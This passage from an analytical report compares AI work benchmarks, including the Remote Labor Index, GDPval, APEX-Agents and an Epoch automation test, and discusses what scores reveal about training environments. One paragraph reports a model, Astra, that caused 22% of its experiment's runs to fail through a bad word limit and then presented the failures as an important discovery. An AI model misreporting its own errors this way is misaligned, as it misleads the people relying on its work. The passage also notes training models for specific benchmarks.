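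OpenAI's newest models have no equivalent figure. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra. The company has since moved to GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2. Without the scores themselves, we can't tell how often a professional would still do better.

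OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate ordinary computer applications, which both freelance and office work require. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists scores of 72.6% for Astra and 72.9% for Fable 5.1, but doesn't state whether they include partial credit. An agent that completes seven of the ten steps in every task would score 70% if the test gives partial credit, and zero if it counts only finished tasks. The scores therefore can't be compared with results from the Remote Labor Index, which gives no partial credit.

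In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch AI's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Fable 5.1 and Astra met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. But none of their work would have been acceptable from a human colleague without revision, so both models scored zero when only fully completed tasks counted.

In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about those models. Anyone relying on the report would have had to find this error, which could take nearly as long as running the experiment. The models did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

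The test slightly understates what models can do, because Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task, which Epoch now partly automates, after Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable charts most of the time. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two newer models and four others, and none met the standard for employees.

### Why the measures disagree

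In February 2026, leading models matched or beat professionals on 74% of GDPval's tasks and about 4% of the freelance projects. Brand and Burnham compare these two tests with a third, APEX-Agents, made by the recruitment and data company Mercor:

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Mostly visual, such as design and video | Banking, consulting and corporate law | Mostly research and writing |
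| Source of tasks | Real freelance projects | Experts, who made them hard for models | Experts |
| Files provided | Only those needed | Many irrelevant ones too | Only those needed |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare with human work | An AI judge applies a rubric | Experts compare with human work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

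The length of the tasks can't explain these scores, because models did much worse on the two-hour tasks than on the seven-hour ones. The kind of output probably matters most, since language models write reports well but are generally weaker with images, sound and 3D shapes. APEX-Agents is also harder because it includes irrelevant files and because its developers looked for tasks that models fail, whereas GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and the files they need.

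The software around a model affects its score too. The Remote Labor Index originally gave agents one hour per project and few useful programs. Even after improvements, agents had to work on Linux, where Photoshop isn't available, so they had to use less capable alternatives.

All three tests leave out much of what makes a job difficult. The agent gets one set of instructions, works alone, and submits one result. It never has to ask what the client meant, respond to criticism, or remember company policy from last month. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves dealing with clients, such as tutoring, and work whose effects take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. A model could therefore get a perfect score on all three tests without being able to replace an employee. Brand and Burnham expect models that score highly to change jobs as coding agents changed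 programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it.

### What the scores owe to training environments

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index is strong evidence that AI systems became more useful for this kind of work, but much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning environments, because other things changed too. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and, where necessary, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent criticised each draft, and the first agent then revised it. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5.

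The models also differ in size, in the text they learned from and in how long they reason. A developer could improve any of these without building new environments.

Even where reinforcement learning raised a score, the gain may not show that skills carried over to untrained tasks. Hong and colleagues observe that companies sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, much as schools prepare students for an exam. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates that professionals use for slides, spreadsheets and documents. If that training improved its results on GDPval v2, the reason may be that the model had practised the kind of work in the test. That would still support Hubinger's proposal, since the environments would have rewarded the right behaviour on tasks people want done. But it would suggest that developers have to build environments for each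 kind of work, at the costs described earlier.

A proper experiment would train copies of one pretrained model with the same computing power, one on programming alone and another on programming, law and finance. Both would then attempt design projects, which neither had practised. Any difference in their results would come from the variety of the training environments.

The Remote Labor Index is too small to detect a modest difference of this sort. With 240 projects and a success rate near 16%, each copy's score would have a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points. The difference between two copies' scores would have a margin of about 6.5 points if the scores were independent. Zeng and colleagues' 400 environments improved their model by 3.4 points, and the index could easily miss an effect of that size. Comparing the copies project by project would help, but the test would probably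 still need several times as many projects, each with its own human reviewers.
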